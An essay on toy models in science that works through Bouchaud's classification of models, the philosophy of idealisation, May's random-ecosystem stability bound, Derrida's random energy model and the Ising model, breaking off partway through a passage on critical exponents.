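# Toy models in science: how stylised and even absurd assumptions can reveal real mechanisms

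## What is a toy model, and how does it differ from calibrated and foundational models?

A toy model is a deliberately simple and unrealistic model that a scientist builds to expose one mechanism. Scientists use them in physics, ecology, economics, sociology and biology. One famous example is a city that is just a grid of squares, where each resident is one of two colours and cares only about the colours of their neighbours. Another contains only one species of predator and one species of prey. Scientists don't mean "toy" as an insult. One person can keep a whole toy model in mind, change a rule and work out what follows, which nobody can do with a model of the world's climate.

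Scientists build most models for different purposes from toy models. An engineer may need to estimate the cost of pumping a fluid through a pipe, and a physicist may want to find the laws that govern atoms. A toy model looks bad by either standard, and some of the hostility to toy models comes from judging them by the wrong standard.

A cup of tea going cold on a desk is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The tea is the *target*, the real system or phenomenon that the modeller wants to learn about. A simple model of it is

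rate of cooling = k × (temperature of the tea − temperature of the room).

The number k is a *free parameter*, meaning that the formula doesn't set its value and we have to estimate it from data. Suppose the room is at 20 °C and the tea cools from 80 °C to a measured 65 °C in ten minutes. The gap between tea and room has shrunk from 60 degrees to 45, or three quarters of its initial size, so k is about 0.029 per minute. Choosing k to match the measurement is *calibration*. The calibrated formula predicts that the gap will shrink to three quarters again in the next ten minutes, leaving the tea at about 54 °C. The *mechanism*, meaning the parts and interactions that together produce the phenomenon, is the flow of heat from the tea to its cooler surroundings, which slows as the gap closes.

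The model also contains *idealisations*, assumptions that the modeller knows are false of the target. Some, called Aristotelian idealisations, leave things out. The formula has no term for the spoon, or for evaporation, although evaporation carries off a good part of the heat from an open cup. Others, called Galilean idealisations, distort the target. The formula gives all the tea one temperature, although in a real cup the surface is cooler than the middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* (Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann) reports a dispute about whether leaving something out is false at all. Some philosophers hold that a partial description is true as far as it goes, while others count it as false when the missing factor makes a causal difference. The tea example gives the second group some support, since leaving out evaporation matters in a way that leaving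 out the colour of the cup does not. Putting evaporation back in would be a *de-idealisation*. Without it, the formula may still fit the thermometer readings fairly well even though its mechanism is partly wrong, because the fitted k absorbs some of the missing heat loss.

### Three kinds of model

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a French physicist who works on finance, sorts models by what their builders want from them. In his 2021 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, published in English as *From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences* (Bouchaud, 2023), he calls the three kinds phenomenological, foundational and metaphorical. A phenomenological model summarises observed behaviour in formulas with free parameters adjusted to fit data. "Calibrated" is a safer name for this kind, because philosophers use "phenomenological" in several incompatible senses.

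Bouchaud's example is a law for fluids such as toothpaste and mayonnaise:

stress = threshold + (shear rate)ˣ.

Stress is the force per unit area pushing the fluid along, and the shear rate measures how fast neighbouring layers slide past one another. Water has no threshold and flows under any stress, however small, while toothpaste stays on the brush until the stress exceeds its threshold. The exponent x sets how steeply the stress rises with the shear rate. If x is one half, quadrupling the shear rate only doubles the stress above the threshold. (Engineers call this the Herschel–Bulkley law and usually multiply the power by another constant, which makes three free parameters.) An engineer can insert the law into the general equations of fluid flow to calculate how much pressure the paste loses along a pipe, and so what it costs to pump.

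A calibrated model succeeds in this sense when its formula matches measurements over some range, so that people who use it within that range get the right answer. The formula does not explain why toothpaste has a threshold. Bouchaud says an explanation would have to start from the molecules and find the collective mechanism that stops them flowing, which would also show where the law stops holding. His deeper complaint is that a modeller can always find the best values of the free parameters, even for a model that is hopelessly wrong. He mentions models in finance that reproduce a given day's observations perfectly but then get the direction of a change wrong. He puts the Black-Scholes-Merton model, the standard formula for pricing financial options, in this class too. A calibrated model fails when its predictions are wrong outside the data used to set its parameters, and a close fit to those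 data does little to prevent this.

With a foundational model, a scientist proposes basic principles from which many phenomena should follow. If the principles pass logical and empirical tests, the model may become a fundamental theory. Bouchaud's example is the model of the atom that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1913. In Bohr's hydrogen atom, a single electron circles the nucleus only on orbits where its angular momentum is a whole-number multiple of a fixed unit. When the electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom emits light of a definite wavelength.

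What Bohr gained over calibration shows up in a single number. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, had found a formula for a series of hydrogen's spectral lines by trial: the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) is 3645 × n²/(n² − 4), where n is a whole number greater than 2. The 3645 was simply the number that worked. Bohr's principles, as Kragh (2013), in *The many faces of the Bohr atom*, sets them out, lead instead to

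1/λ = Z²R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²), with R = 2π²me⁴/h³c.

Here λ is the wavelength, Z the charge of the nucleus, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of the two orbits, m and e the mass and charge of the electron, h Planck's constant and c the speed of light. Setting Z = 1 and n₁ = 2 gives Balmer's formula, with 4/R in place of his 3645. Every quantity in R was already known from other experiments, so Bohr had no parameters to fit.

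Bohr's model also gave a result for an atom he had not built it around. In 1896 Williamina Fleming, who examined photographic plates at the Harvard College Observatory, had measured an odd series of lines in the star ζ Puppis. The observatory's director attributed them first to an unknown element and later to hydrogen. Bohr said they came from helium that had lost one of its two electrons. With Z = 2, his formula made the constant in front of the bracket exactly four times hydrogen's. *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (McEachern and Friedrich, 2024) describes how the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler then pointed out that the measured ratio was about 4.0016. Bohr had idealised the nucleus as immovable. When he let it move, by replacing the electron's mass m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus, the ratio came out at 4.00163. This is a clean example of de-idealisation,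 because he removed one false assumption, used masses that physicists already knew, and adjusted no free parameters.

Bohr's model gave poor results for ordinary helium, which has two electrons. His arrangement put the energy needed to remove one electron at 28.8 electronvolts, against an accepted measurement of 25.4 ± 0.25, according to Gimeno and Xipell (2025), in *Blurred orbits and blurred particles*. Physicists tried other arrangements. The one that looked most reasonable by the early 1920s, with two orbits crossing at an angle, gave 20.7. Someone with a calibrated model would have adjusted a parameter. Here physicists took the wrong results as evidence against the model's principles, which helped persuade them to give up orbits for the quantum mechanics of 1925 and 1926. Bohr himself had never treated the model as finished. Around 1920 he replaced his flat rings of electrons with interlocking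 ellipses, and Kragh remarks that, strictly speaking, there was a series of Bohr atoms rather than just one.

The Bohr atom is a slightly awkward example of success, because it did not become the fundamental theory. Bouchaud says it contained the premises of quantum mechanics, which is fair, since physicists kept the idea that an atom has definite energy levels and dropped the planet-like orbits. His other example, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, has fared worse by his account, because experiments keep finding systematic errors in how people decide. Its defenders can reply that the errors average out over a whole economy, but that is an additional assumption, and Bouchaud thinks the errors may instead reinforce each other when people influence one another.

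Bouchaud's third kind, the metaphorical model, is what most scientists call a toy model. Its builder does not try to match any observation in detail. The assumptions are crude and may look absurd, but their consequences resemble something real and are hard to guess without doing the mathematics. One of his examples is the Hopfield network, a model of memory whose "neurons" barely resemble real nerve cells. A toy model succeeds when it reveals a mechanism that was hard to see before and suggests further observations that could support or refute that mechanism. It fails if those observations contradict the mechanism, or if the result was obvious from the assumptions. Missing a measured value by a fifth is not a failure at this stage, because Bouchaud wants the mechanism confirmed qualitatively before anyone fits numbers.

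He treats these divisions loosely. In a footnote he calls them "neither exhaustive nor exclusive", gives machine learning as a kind of modelling that falls outside them, and denies that any kind ranks above the others. An earlier article, Bouchaud (2019), in *Econophysics*, divides the field differently, into phenomenological, metaphorical and "realistic" models. The realistic ones are agent-based models, simulations of many individuals who follow rules and interact. In the lecture he says that agent-based models are meant to be foundational but are so complicated that researchers have to simplify them to see what is going on inside, which makes them metaphorical. A toy model can also move the other way, gaining realistic detail until people can use it in practice. The Bohr atom, as teachers now use it, is arguably much closer to a toy model than to a foundational one. Physicists no longer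 present it as the truth about atoms, but teachers still draw it because a student who has followed one electron between a few permitted orbits understands why a gas emits sharp lines of colour.

### What makes a model a toy

*Understanding (With) Toy Models*, by the philosophers of science Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), comes closer to a definition than Bouchaud's practitioner's sketch. It gives three marks of a toy model. The model is strongly idealised, usually by both omission and distortion. It is extremely simple, in that it represents only a few of the factors responsible for a phenomenon. And it has a target phenomenon, unlike, say, a cleaned-up summary of a data set.

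A model's simplicity is separate from its degree of idealisation. A model can have very few parts and still describe its target almost accurately, or have thousands of parts that are all badly distorted. Toy models are both extremely simple and highly idealised, though no sharp boundary separates them from other models. Reutlinger and colleagues accept that the concept is vague but point out that vague concepts can still have clear cases.

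They do draw one firm distinction, between *embedded* and *autonomous* toy models. An embedded toy model is a model of a well-confirmed general theory, so the theory's laws hold in it. Their main example has only two bodies, the Sun and one planet. The modeller takes Newton's laws of motion, assumes that gravity between the two bodies is the only force, and derives the planet's path, which is approximately an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The model has all three marks of a toy, but nobody finds it suspicious, because Newton's theory also covers what the modeller left out. An astronomer can therefore work out how much error an omission would cause before deciding to make it. Jupiter, for example, has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass and never comes much closer to the Earth than four times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so its pull on the Earth is always less than a ten-thousandth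 of the Sun's.

An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. One example is the city of coloured squares, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Reutlinger and colleagues add a less familiar case from econophysics, which applies statistical physics to economic questions. In 2000, Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko proposed a model of agents who have money but no other properties, such as preferences, plans or intelligence. At each step the model picks two agents at random, pools their money, and gives a random fraction of the pool to one and the rest to the other. If the two hold 30 and 10 and the fraction is a quarter, they leave with 10 and 30. The number of agents and the total amount of money never change. After many exchanges the holdings settle into an exponential distribution, with many agents holding little and very few holding a lot. The distribution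 of incomes in many real economies has that shape over most of its range.

The exchange rule is copied from the way physicists treat colliding gas molecules, which pass energy back and forth. But statistical mechanics is a well-confirmed theory of gases, not of wages. An astronomer can estimate how much leaving out Jupiter matters, but nobody can do the same for the preferences and plans left out here. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, a later paper on the same distinction, describes the merit of an embedded toy model as borrowed from its theory and the merit of an autonomous one as puzzling. Most of the dispute over whether toy models explain anything is about autonomous ones.

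Some toy models fall in between. Physicists can solve quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons, at low energies only with heavy computer simulation. The MIT bag model replaces the full theory with a hard sphere in which quarks move freely but cannot escape. Reutlinger and colleagues class it as autonomous because it is not, in the strict sense, a model of the theory. Yet it takes its one central feature, the confinement of quarks, from the theory, and physicists justify it with a story that connects the two. Reutlinger and colleagues leave such cases for later work, which seems wise because the credit a bag model deserves depends on how good that story is.

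### Approximations, minimal models and exploratory models

In an old joke, a dairy farmer asks a physicist how to get more milk, and the physicist begins, "Assume a spherical cow in a vacuum." A spherical cow is usually just an aid to calculation, though people often tell the joke about toy models. Treating a cow as a sphere can give a rough but usable estimate of its heat loss without revealing any mechanism in cows.

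The philosopher John Norton, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguishes approximations from idealisations. Saying that the pendulum on the wall takes roughly two seconds per swing is an approximation, an inexact statement about that pendulum. Reasoning about a weight with no size on a string with no mass is an idealisation, because it introduces a second, imaginary pendulum to stand for the real one. On this view, a toy model is an idealisation, since it is a small invented system. A scientist who uses one must explain how anything true of the invented system carries over to the system it represents, whereas an approximation needs only a margin of error.

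Practising physicists have drawn similar distinctions. Gelfert (2019), in *Cultures of Modelling*, discusses seven types of model that the physicist Rudolf Peierls listed in 1980, including approximations, simplifications and "instructive" models. One of the simplifications is Peter Debye's account of how solids store heat. Debye knew how solids behave near absolute zero and the total number of ways their atoms can vibrate, and his formula draws a smooth curve between the two. It works surprisingly well, so some researchers forgot that the middle of the curve was only an interpolation. They subtracted the curve from measurements on beryllium, found a hump, and mistook it for a change in the metal. Peierls's instructive models are further from reality and are the closest of his types to what others call toy models. He doesn't require them to have a quantitative justification, only to give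 insight and perhaps an order of magnitude.

Joshua Luczak, a philosopher of physics, disputes that a toy model needs a target. He argues in *Talk about toy models* (2017) that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything, and supports the point with historical examples in *Toys as tools for good science* (2023). His main case is the Kac ring, in which black and white balls sit in a circle. At every tick, each ball moves one place round and changes colour if it crosses a marked point. If all the balls start white, the colours typically drift towards an even mixture, although the rule works equally well in reverse and the original arrangement eventually comes back exactly. Physicists use the ring to think about how a one-way drift towards equilibrium can arise from laws that have no preferred direction in time. Whether this counts against the third mark depends on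 how broad a target may be. The ring has a target if "the approach to equilibrium" counts as a phenomenon. It has none if a target must be a particular gas, but that requirement would also cast doubt on Schelling's model, which is about segregation in general.

The same question separates toy models from two close relatives. Axel Gelfert compares all three in *Probing Possibilities*. He argues that in each case the modeller stipulates a small world and lets it run, and that the result is not judged mainly by whether it matches a particular real system. Such models can help us find out what could be the case as well as what is. The three kinds overlap a good deal but differ in emphasis. *Minimal models* are so stripped down that some philosophers deny they resemble their targets in any relevant way. Defenders of this view say that a minimal model of a flowing liquid is useful because the model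 and the liquid belong to a large class of systems that behave the same way at large scales, whatever they are made of. Critics doubt that this can explain the liquid's behaviour unless the model and the liquid share some feature.

*Exploratory models* are starting points. A researcher may begin one without a definite target and find the target later. Gelfert (2018), in *Models in Search of Targets*, illustrates this with Turing patterns, the spots and stripes that can form when two chemicals react and spread at different speeds. A model can carry more than one of these labels. Reutlinger and colleagues list the Lotka–Volterra model, the source of the predator and prey in the opening paragraph, among their standard toy models. Gelfert cites it as exploratory because ecologists could start from it and build more accurate models, even though its rising and falling numbers do not accurately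 describe any actual population.

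## How can an absurd assumption reveal a real mechanism?

The Lotka–Volterra model needs only a few coefficients because it has two species. With a hundred species, an ecologist would need 9,900 numbers to describe the effect of each species on every other. In *Fixed-Point Abundances and the Onset of Extinctions in Multispecies Lotka-Volterra Ecosystems*, Jacquod (2026) considers it impossible in practice to determine so many accurately. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, drew these effects at random instead. He was following Eugene Wigner, who had used random numbers in place of the unknown forces inside heavy atomic nuclei. In 1980 the physicist Bernard Derrida did something similar with the energies of a disordered material.

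Real species and molecules don't behave like this, but both models are simple enough to solve on paper, so we can see exactly where the false assumption enters and how much of the result depends on it.

### May's random ecosystem

Most ecologists in 1972 believed that complexity makes an ecosystem stable. *Diversity/Complexity/Stability* (Dunne) traces the idea back to at least 1880, and adds that most ecologists then saw little value in mathematics. Robert MacArthur justified the belief in 1955 by arguing that a food web is steadier if energy has more alternative routes through it (Thorne, 2026, *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*). For example, a fox that eats voles, rabbits and beetles can survive a bad year for voles. The first sign that the belief might be wrong came in 1970, when Gardner and Ashby simulated randomly connected systems of up to ten variables. They found that the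 systems became unstable once the connections were too dense, and May then worked out the general rule.

He started from an ecosystem in equilibrium, with every population constant, and asked what happens after a small disturbance. Let xᵢ be the amount by which species i is above or below its equilibrium. While the disturbance is small,

rate of change of xᵢ = −d·xᵢ + (the sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over all other species j).

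The first term is self-damping, which would return a species on its own to equilibrium at a rate d, the same for all S species. Mᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i. It is zero with probability 1 − C, and otherwise a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent of all the others. A species is therefore as likely to help another as to harm it. The independence is absurd because it means that hares are no more likely to suffer from lynx if lynx benefit from hares.

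With C = 0.1, σ = 0.3 and S = 100, about ten other species act on each species, each with a strength of about 0.3. If all ten effects had the same sign, they would add up to around 3 for each unit of disturbance. Because their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the combined effect is typically σ√(SC) = 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95.

That is the push from a haphazard disturbance. For real trouble there must be a disturbance whose pattern the interactions reproduce, so that it feeds itself. Mathematicians call such a pattern an eigenvector, and the factor by which the interactions multiply it is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues here are complex numbers. The real part gives the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives the speed of any oscillation. For a large random matrix like May's, they fill a disc around zero whose radius is σ√(SC), the same number as before. Self-damping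 subtracts d from every eigenvalue, which slides the whole disc to the left. If the disc then lies entirely to the left of zero, every disturbance dies away. If its right edge crosses zero, at least one pattern grows. So the equilibrium is stable when

σ√(SC) < d.

With d = 1, the community of 100 species is stable, since 0.95 is less than 1. With 150 species, the left side is 0.3 × √15, or about 1.16, so the community is unstable. The border lies between 111 and 112 species. The change is sharp in large communities, where almost every set of random numbers produces a stable community below the border and an unstable one above it.

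May saw two practical hints in the inequality. A species that interacts with many others should do so weakly, and a community is more likely to be stable if it is divided into blocks. Using Gardner and Ashby's simulations, he noted that 12 species with 15 per cent of the possible links were almost never stable, but the same density of links arranged as three separate groups of four gave a stable community 35 per cent of the time.

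Different parts of the result depend on different assumptions. The square root comes from the random signs. If every interaction were helpful, the pushes would add up instead of cancelling. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) gives a formula for this case, by which the community in our example would become unstable at 43 species. The disc is round because Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ are independent. The shape of the distribution hardly matters, because in May's case only the spread σ enters the condition.

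### Lynx, hares and negative populations

Allesina and Tang replaced the independence assumption with a more sensible one. In their predator–prey version, whenever one species gains from another, the other loses. This creates a corrective loop in which more lynx lead to fewer hares, and fewer hares lead to fewer lynx. Competition has the opposite effect, because a rise in one species depresses the other, which then competes less and lets the first rise further.

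Thorne writes their condition as σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects within a pair. May's model has ρ = 0, which gives a limit of 111 species in our example. If the strengths come from a normal distribution, predator–prey pairs have ρ ≈ −0.64, which raises the limit to 841, while an even mixture of competition and mutual help has ρ ≈ +0.64, which lowers it to 41. In the extreme case ρ = −1, where each predator gains exactly what its prey loses, the interactions can make populations oscillate but cannot make a disturbance grow, so the community can be any size.

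The figure of 111 is therefore an artefact of the absurd assumption. The direction of the effect depends much less on that assumption, since adding species still brings the community closer to instability for any ρ above −1.

Critics of May had long complained that random matrices lack the structure of real food webs, but adding more of that structure made predator–prey webs less stable. Allesina and Tang tried two standard ways of adding it, with C = 0.1 and σ half as large as d. Predator–prey webs without further structure were stable at least half the time up to 314 species. The limit fell to 298 in the cascade model, where species have a rank and eat only those below them, and to 149 in the niche model, which imitates measured food webs more closely. Both limits are still above the 50 species of the fully random case. Allesina and Tang also found that an abundance of weak interactions,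 which many ecologists thought stabilising, destabilises predator–prey webs. They suspect that the effects of realistic structure and weak interactions may partly offset each other in nature, for instance if predators with many kinds of prey affect each kind only weakly.

A. Roberts made a different objection in 1974. May had assumed an equilibrium without calculating the populations in it, so, as *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) notes, his approach did not show whether the equilibrium was feasible. An equilibrium can be mathematically stable even if it includes negative populations, which cannot exist in nature.

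To estimate how much this matters, we can take a Lotka–Volterra model in which every species would have a population of 1 if it lived alone, and add random interactions with the same σ and C as before. Each population then differs from 1 by a sum of about SC random terms, each proportional to another species' population. If V is the variance of the populations, this gives V = SCσ²(1 + V). With 30 species, SCσ² is 0.27 and V is about 0.37. The populations roughly follow a normal curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.61, and about 5 per cent of that curve lies below zero. One or two of the 30 species would therefore need a negative population, which in reality means they would have died out, even though May's condition holds for up to 111 species.

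Jacquod describes a general consensus that, as interactions strengthen or species are added, some species usually go extinct before the equilibrium becomes unstable. Roberts was therefore right that problems begin before the threshold in May's inequality. But his objection doesn't restore the old belief, because it implies that a large random community is even more fragile than May's inequality suggests. It also adds a testable prediction about the order of events.

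### Testing the idea on bacteria

Observations in the wild don't clearly show whether complex ecosystems are more stable. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) contrasts species-rich rainforests, which tend to be steady, with sparser arctic communities, which often undergo large fluctuations and extinctions. According to *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?*, laboratory and field experiments tend to find that diverse communities are more productive and less variable. But *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (2016) found no relationship between complexity and stability.

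Part of the trouble is that "stability" can mean different things. May asked whether a community returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, while a field ecologist might measure how much plant cover varies from year to year. Real ecosystems such as rainforests are also not a random sample of possible ecosystems, because we see only the ones that lasted. If randomly assembled communities fail and real ones persist, the real ones must have some feature that the random ones lack. May drew this conclusion himself. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls his paper something of a polemic and quotes his advice to look for the "devious strategies" that keep real ecosystems stable.

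A fairer test needs communities assembled without regard to which species eat or poison each other. In 2022 Hu, Amor and colleagues, in *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms*, built such communities using 48 kinds of bacteria isolated from land environments. They varied the number of species, from 2 to 48, and the strength of the interactions, which they increased by supplying more food. According to *What drives ecosystems to instability?* from MIT News, better-fed populations grow larger and change their surroundings more, for example by making them acidic.

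As either quantity increased, the communities went through three phases. At first all the species coexisted in a steady state. Then some died out while the survivors remained steady. Finally the populations fluctuated persistently. In *Distinct dynamic phases observed in bacterial microcosms*, Aparicio and Liu (2023) point out that the communities lost species before they lost stability, as Roberts's objection would lead us to expect. Jeff Gore, the senior researcher, stressed how little his team had needed to know: "We don't even know which species are helping or hurting which other species."

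May's equation holds only for small disturbances, so it can predict that a disturbance will grow but not where it will end up. In the third phase, the bacterial communities fluctuated endlessly rather than collapsing, and the fluctuating communities tended to keep a larger share of their species.

In a follow-up study, *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) made 17 communities of 20 species each from a library of 80. Eight communities kept fluctuating and nine stabilised, and the fluctuating ones held about twice as many surviving species. On the sixth day the researchers added a new species, which established itself in 8 of 61 attempts on fluctuating communities and 1 of 60 on stable ones. A Lotka–Volterra model with random interaction strengths showed the same pattern.

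This is good evidence that a few statistics can govern how a large community behaves, but it is not a test of May's formula. The bacteria mostly competed, so the average interaction was not zero, and the theory being tested was a later version of May's model that includes extinction and new arrivals. The bacteria also lived in laboratory cultures, and in the follow-up the researchers diluted the cultures every day and added more of every species. Aparicio and Liu list larger scales, structured communities and uneven environments as open questions. *Interplay of structured and random interactions in complex ecosystems dynamics* reports only qualitative corroboration and says it is unclear how widely the conclusions hold.

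Theorists keep changing one assumption at a time. In *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?*, Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues (2026) let the interactions fluctuate, whereas May had held them fixed. When the pattern of interactions changes, it disrupts the growth of any disturbance that was building along the old pattern. In their model the limit on σ√(SC) is always higher than May's, and it rises as the fluctuations get faster. If the interactions change about as quickly as a species recovers on its own, their equation puts the limit at about 1.53 instead of 1, which would raise our maximum from 111 species to 259.

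Thorne wants to drop random matrices and ask which structures keep a particular system stable as it grows. In his simplest test, exchanges in which one species gains exactly what another loses have no effect on stability, and only imbalances can reduce it. The 2024 paper on competitive systems shows that stability can increase with size and interaction strength in some random systems, without any special structure. This is the most serious challenge to May's general conclusion, because it keeps the randomness and still reverses the result.

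### Derrida's random energies

If you cool a liquid fast enough to stop it from crystallising, it becomes more and more viscous until it no longer flows and is a glass. Its molecules are about as disordered as they were in the liquid, so it is hard to say what has stopped them moving.

Derrida's random energy model contains N units, called spins, each of which can point up or down, so there are 2ᴺ possible configurations. In a real material, the energy of a configuration depends on which molecules are next to each other. Derrida ignored this and drew each configuration's energy independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance NJ²/2, where J sets the scale.

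Bouchaud calls this assumption almost absurd, because moving a single molecule in a liquid barely changes the total energy. In the model, flipping one spin out of a thousand replaces the total energy with an unrelated value, typically about 30J away, whereas in a realistic model the flip would change the energy by something like J.

The solution takes only a few lines. Write e for the energy per spin. The number of configurations with energy per spin close to e is the total number, 2ᴺ, times the probability of drawing that energy, which is proportional to exp(−Ne²/J²). The entropy per spin is the logarithm of this number divided by N, so for large N it is

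s(e) = ln 2 − e²/J².

With a thousand spins, there are roughly 10¹⁹² configurations near e = −0.5J and 10²³ near −0.8J. Near −0.9J the expected number is about 10⁻⁵¹, so in practice there are none. The cutoff is where s(e) = 0, at e = −J√(ln 2), or about −0.83J.

To find the temperature at which this happens, we use the definition of temperature in statistical physics. With suitable units, 1/T is the slope of the entropy as a function of energy, which here is −2e/J². Cooling therefore lowers the energy according to e = −J²/(2T), until it reaches the bottom at

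T = J/(2√(ln 2)) ≈ 0.60J.

Below this temperature the system can't lower its energy any further, and it stays in one of a few lowest-energy configurations. It runs out of entropy well above absolute zero, whereas magnets that don't interact run out only at absolute zero. I doubt many people would have guessed this from the assumptions.

The formula's simple form and the exact temperature of the transition depend on the energies being independent. To relax that assumption, physicists use models in which random forces act on groups of p spins. The correlation between the energies of two configurations is then qᵖ, where q measures how alike they are, from 1 for identical configurations to 0 for unrelated ones. Flipping one spin in a thousand gives q = 0.998. With p = 3 the correlation is 0.994, a sensible value for two nearly identical configurations. As p grows without limit, the correlation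 falls to zero and the model becomes Derrida's. For every p from 3 upwards, the system still freezes suddenly into a few configurations, although the temperature at which this happens changes. With p = 2 it freezes in a different, more gradual way. The absurd assumption is therefore the extreme case of a range of milder ones, most of which lead to the same kind of freezing.

Derrida's model resembles a real glass in some ways. In 1948 the chemist Walter Kauzmann noticed that the entropy of a supercooled liquid falls faster on cooling than that of the crystal. If you extend the measured curves to lower temperatures, the difference between them disappears well above absolute zero, much as the entropy does in Derrida's model. The model's heat capacity also drops abruptly at the transition, from about 1.39 per spin to zero, without any latent heat. Real liquids likewise lose much of their heat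 capacity when they turn to glass, and they release no latent heat. The model's frozen configuration also has no visible order to distinguish it from the others.

The resemblance has limits. In the laboratory, a liquid becomes a glass when its molecules can no longer rearrange in the time available, so the transition temperature depends on the cooling rate. The Kauzmann temperature is lower, and nobody has reached it with the liquid still in equilibrium. Derrida's model also leaves out space and molecules that have to squeeze past each other, so it cannot give a viscosity by itself.

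Bouchaud names Derrida's paper as the precursor of random first-order transition theory (RFOT), which tries to fill this gap. In RFOT, a cold liquid is a patchwork of regions, each stuck in one of many disordered arrangements. As the liquid cools, fewer arrangements are available, so larger regions have to rearrange together, which takes longer.

Physicists still disagree about whether this is right. The entropy may never reach zero in three dimensions, in which case no true transition underlies the slowdown. A rival account, dynamic facilitation, does not need a transition. In this account, molecules can move only next to a spot that is already mobile, and the liquid slows because such spots become rare.

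Computer simulations have clarified the argument but not settled it. By letting particles of different sizes swap places, researchers can bring simulated liquids to equilibrium at temperatures that ordinary simulations cannot reach. At those temperatures the entropy keeps falling, as RFOT requires. But the swaps speed up the motion enormously without changing the possible arrangements, so critics question how a shortage of arrangements can be slowing the liquid down. Defenders reply that the swaps let the simulated liquid move between arrangements by routes that real molecules cannot take.

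### Chance in place of detail

The randomness in both models is fairly harmless. When thousands of unknown numbers contribute to a result, their average and spread often matter more than their individual values, and drawing them at random is a reasonable way to admit that we don't know them. Assuming that they are independent is more questionable. Both models let us relax that assumption gradually, by changing ρ for the ecosystem or p for the glass, and see how the conclusion changes. In May's model the threshold moves a long way, but it disappears only in the extreme case where gains and losses match perfectly.

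Toy models also help because their conclusions follow strictly from their assumptions. Anyone who accepts May's assumptions must accept his inequality, so his critics had to say which assumption they rejected and what should replace it. This led them to study negative populations, predator–prey pairs and changing interactions. MacArthur's argument about alternative routes for energy sounded at least as plausible as May's, but it was much harder to say what would have to be false for it to fail.

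Researchers can also look for the cause in each model elsewhere. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, says that toy models may reveal the minimum that a collective property requires. In Derrida's model, sudden freezing requires only that the supply of low-energy configurations runs out at a temperature above zero, and physicists can try to measure that supply in a real liquid. In May's model, instability requires only interactions that are numerous and strong enough, and Gore's group was able to cause it by feeding bacteria. The same cause may operate in finance. Bouchaud notes that people believed spreading risk among many banks would make the financial system safer, but the same links also spread the loss of confidence in 2008. In 2011, May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England wrote about banks as ecosystems.

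## Why can a model that omits almost everything give the right numbers?

Ecologists judge May's model by the kind of behaviour it produces, and don't expect its limit of 111 species to match a count in a real forest. Physicists judge Derrida's model the same way. Two other toy models are just as unrealistic, yet some of their numbers agree closely with measurements. One is a grid of arrows that stands for a magnet and also describes fluids near a particular temperature and pressure. The other is a table of random numbers that predicts how the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei are spaced. Both succeed because of *universality*, which means that systems with different small-scale details can behave identically on a large scale.

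### A magnet made of arrows

Iron stops being a permanent magnet above about 770 °C. In 1920 the German physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed a simple model of how a magnet might do this, and he gave it to his student Ernst Ising as a thesis problem. Each site of a regular lattice has a spin s, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy is

E = −J × (the sum of sᵢsⱼ over all neighbouring pairs),

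so neighbours that agree lower the energy by J and neighbours that disagree raise it by J. Heat works against agreement. If we measure temperature in units of energy, the probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(−E/T). On a square grid at T = 2.27J, for example, a spin with three neighbours up and one down is about six times as likely to point up as down.

Ising solved the model for a chain of spins in 1924 and found that it did not become a magnet. Reversing every spin to the right of some point in an aligned chain raises the energy by only 2J, because only one neighbouring pair then disagrees. At T = J/2, about one neighbouring pair in 56 disagrees, so the chain consists of stretches averaging about 56 spins, each all up or all down. Cooling lengthens the stretches, but they remain finite at any temperature above zero, and over a long chain the ups and downs cancel. Ising wrongly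 guessed that the same would happen in three dimensions.

On a square grid, reversing a patch of spins leaves neighbouring spins on either side of its edge pointing in opposite directions. Rudolf Peierls used this in 1936 to argue that the grid can stay ordered. Each unit of edge adds 2J of energy, which multiplies the edge's probability by exp(−2J/T). The edge can continue in at most three directions at each step, so each step at most triples the number of possible edges. At T = J, each step therefore multiplies the expected number of edges by at most 3 × exp(−2), or about 0.41. Long edges are therefore rare, and most spins keep pointing the same way.

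In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly and found that order disappears at T = 2J/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.27J. Until then, according to McKenzie, many scientists doubted that forces between neighbours could create order over long distances. Many also thought the model irrelevant to magnetism, because it ignores the quantum mechanics of real magnetic forces.

Their attitude changed between about 1950 and 1965, partly because of a different reading of the spins. If "up" means that a molecule occupies a site and "down" means that the site is empty, the same formula describes molecules that attract their neighbours. The magnet becomes a crude fluid, with a dense liquid phase and a thin vapour phase. (The Hopfield network later reused the formula for memory.)

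### One exponent for fluids and magnets

As a magnet warms towards its critical temperature Tc, its magnetisation M, the surplus of ups over downs, shrinks to zero according to

M ∝ (1 − T/Tc)ᵝ.

The power β is a *critical exponent*. For a fluid, M is the difference in density between the liquid and its vapour. In a sealed vessel of water, this difference vanishes at about 374 °C, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. If we move a hundred times closer to Tc, M shrinks by a factor of 10 when β is 0.5, by 4.5 when β is 0.326, and by 1.8 when β is 0.125.

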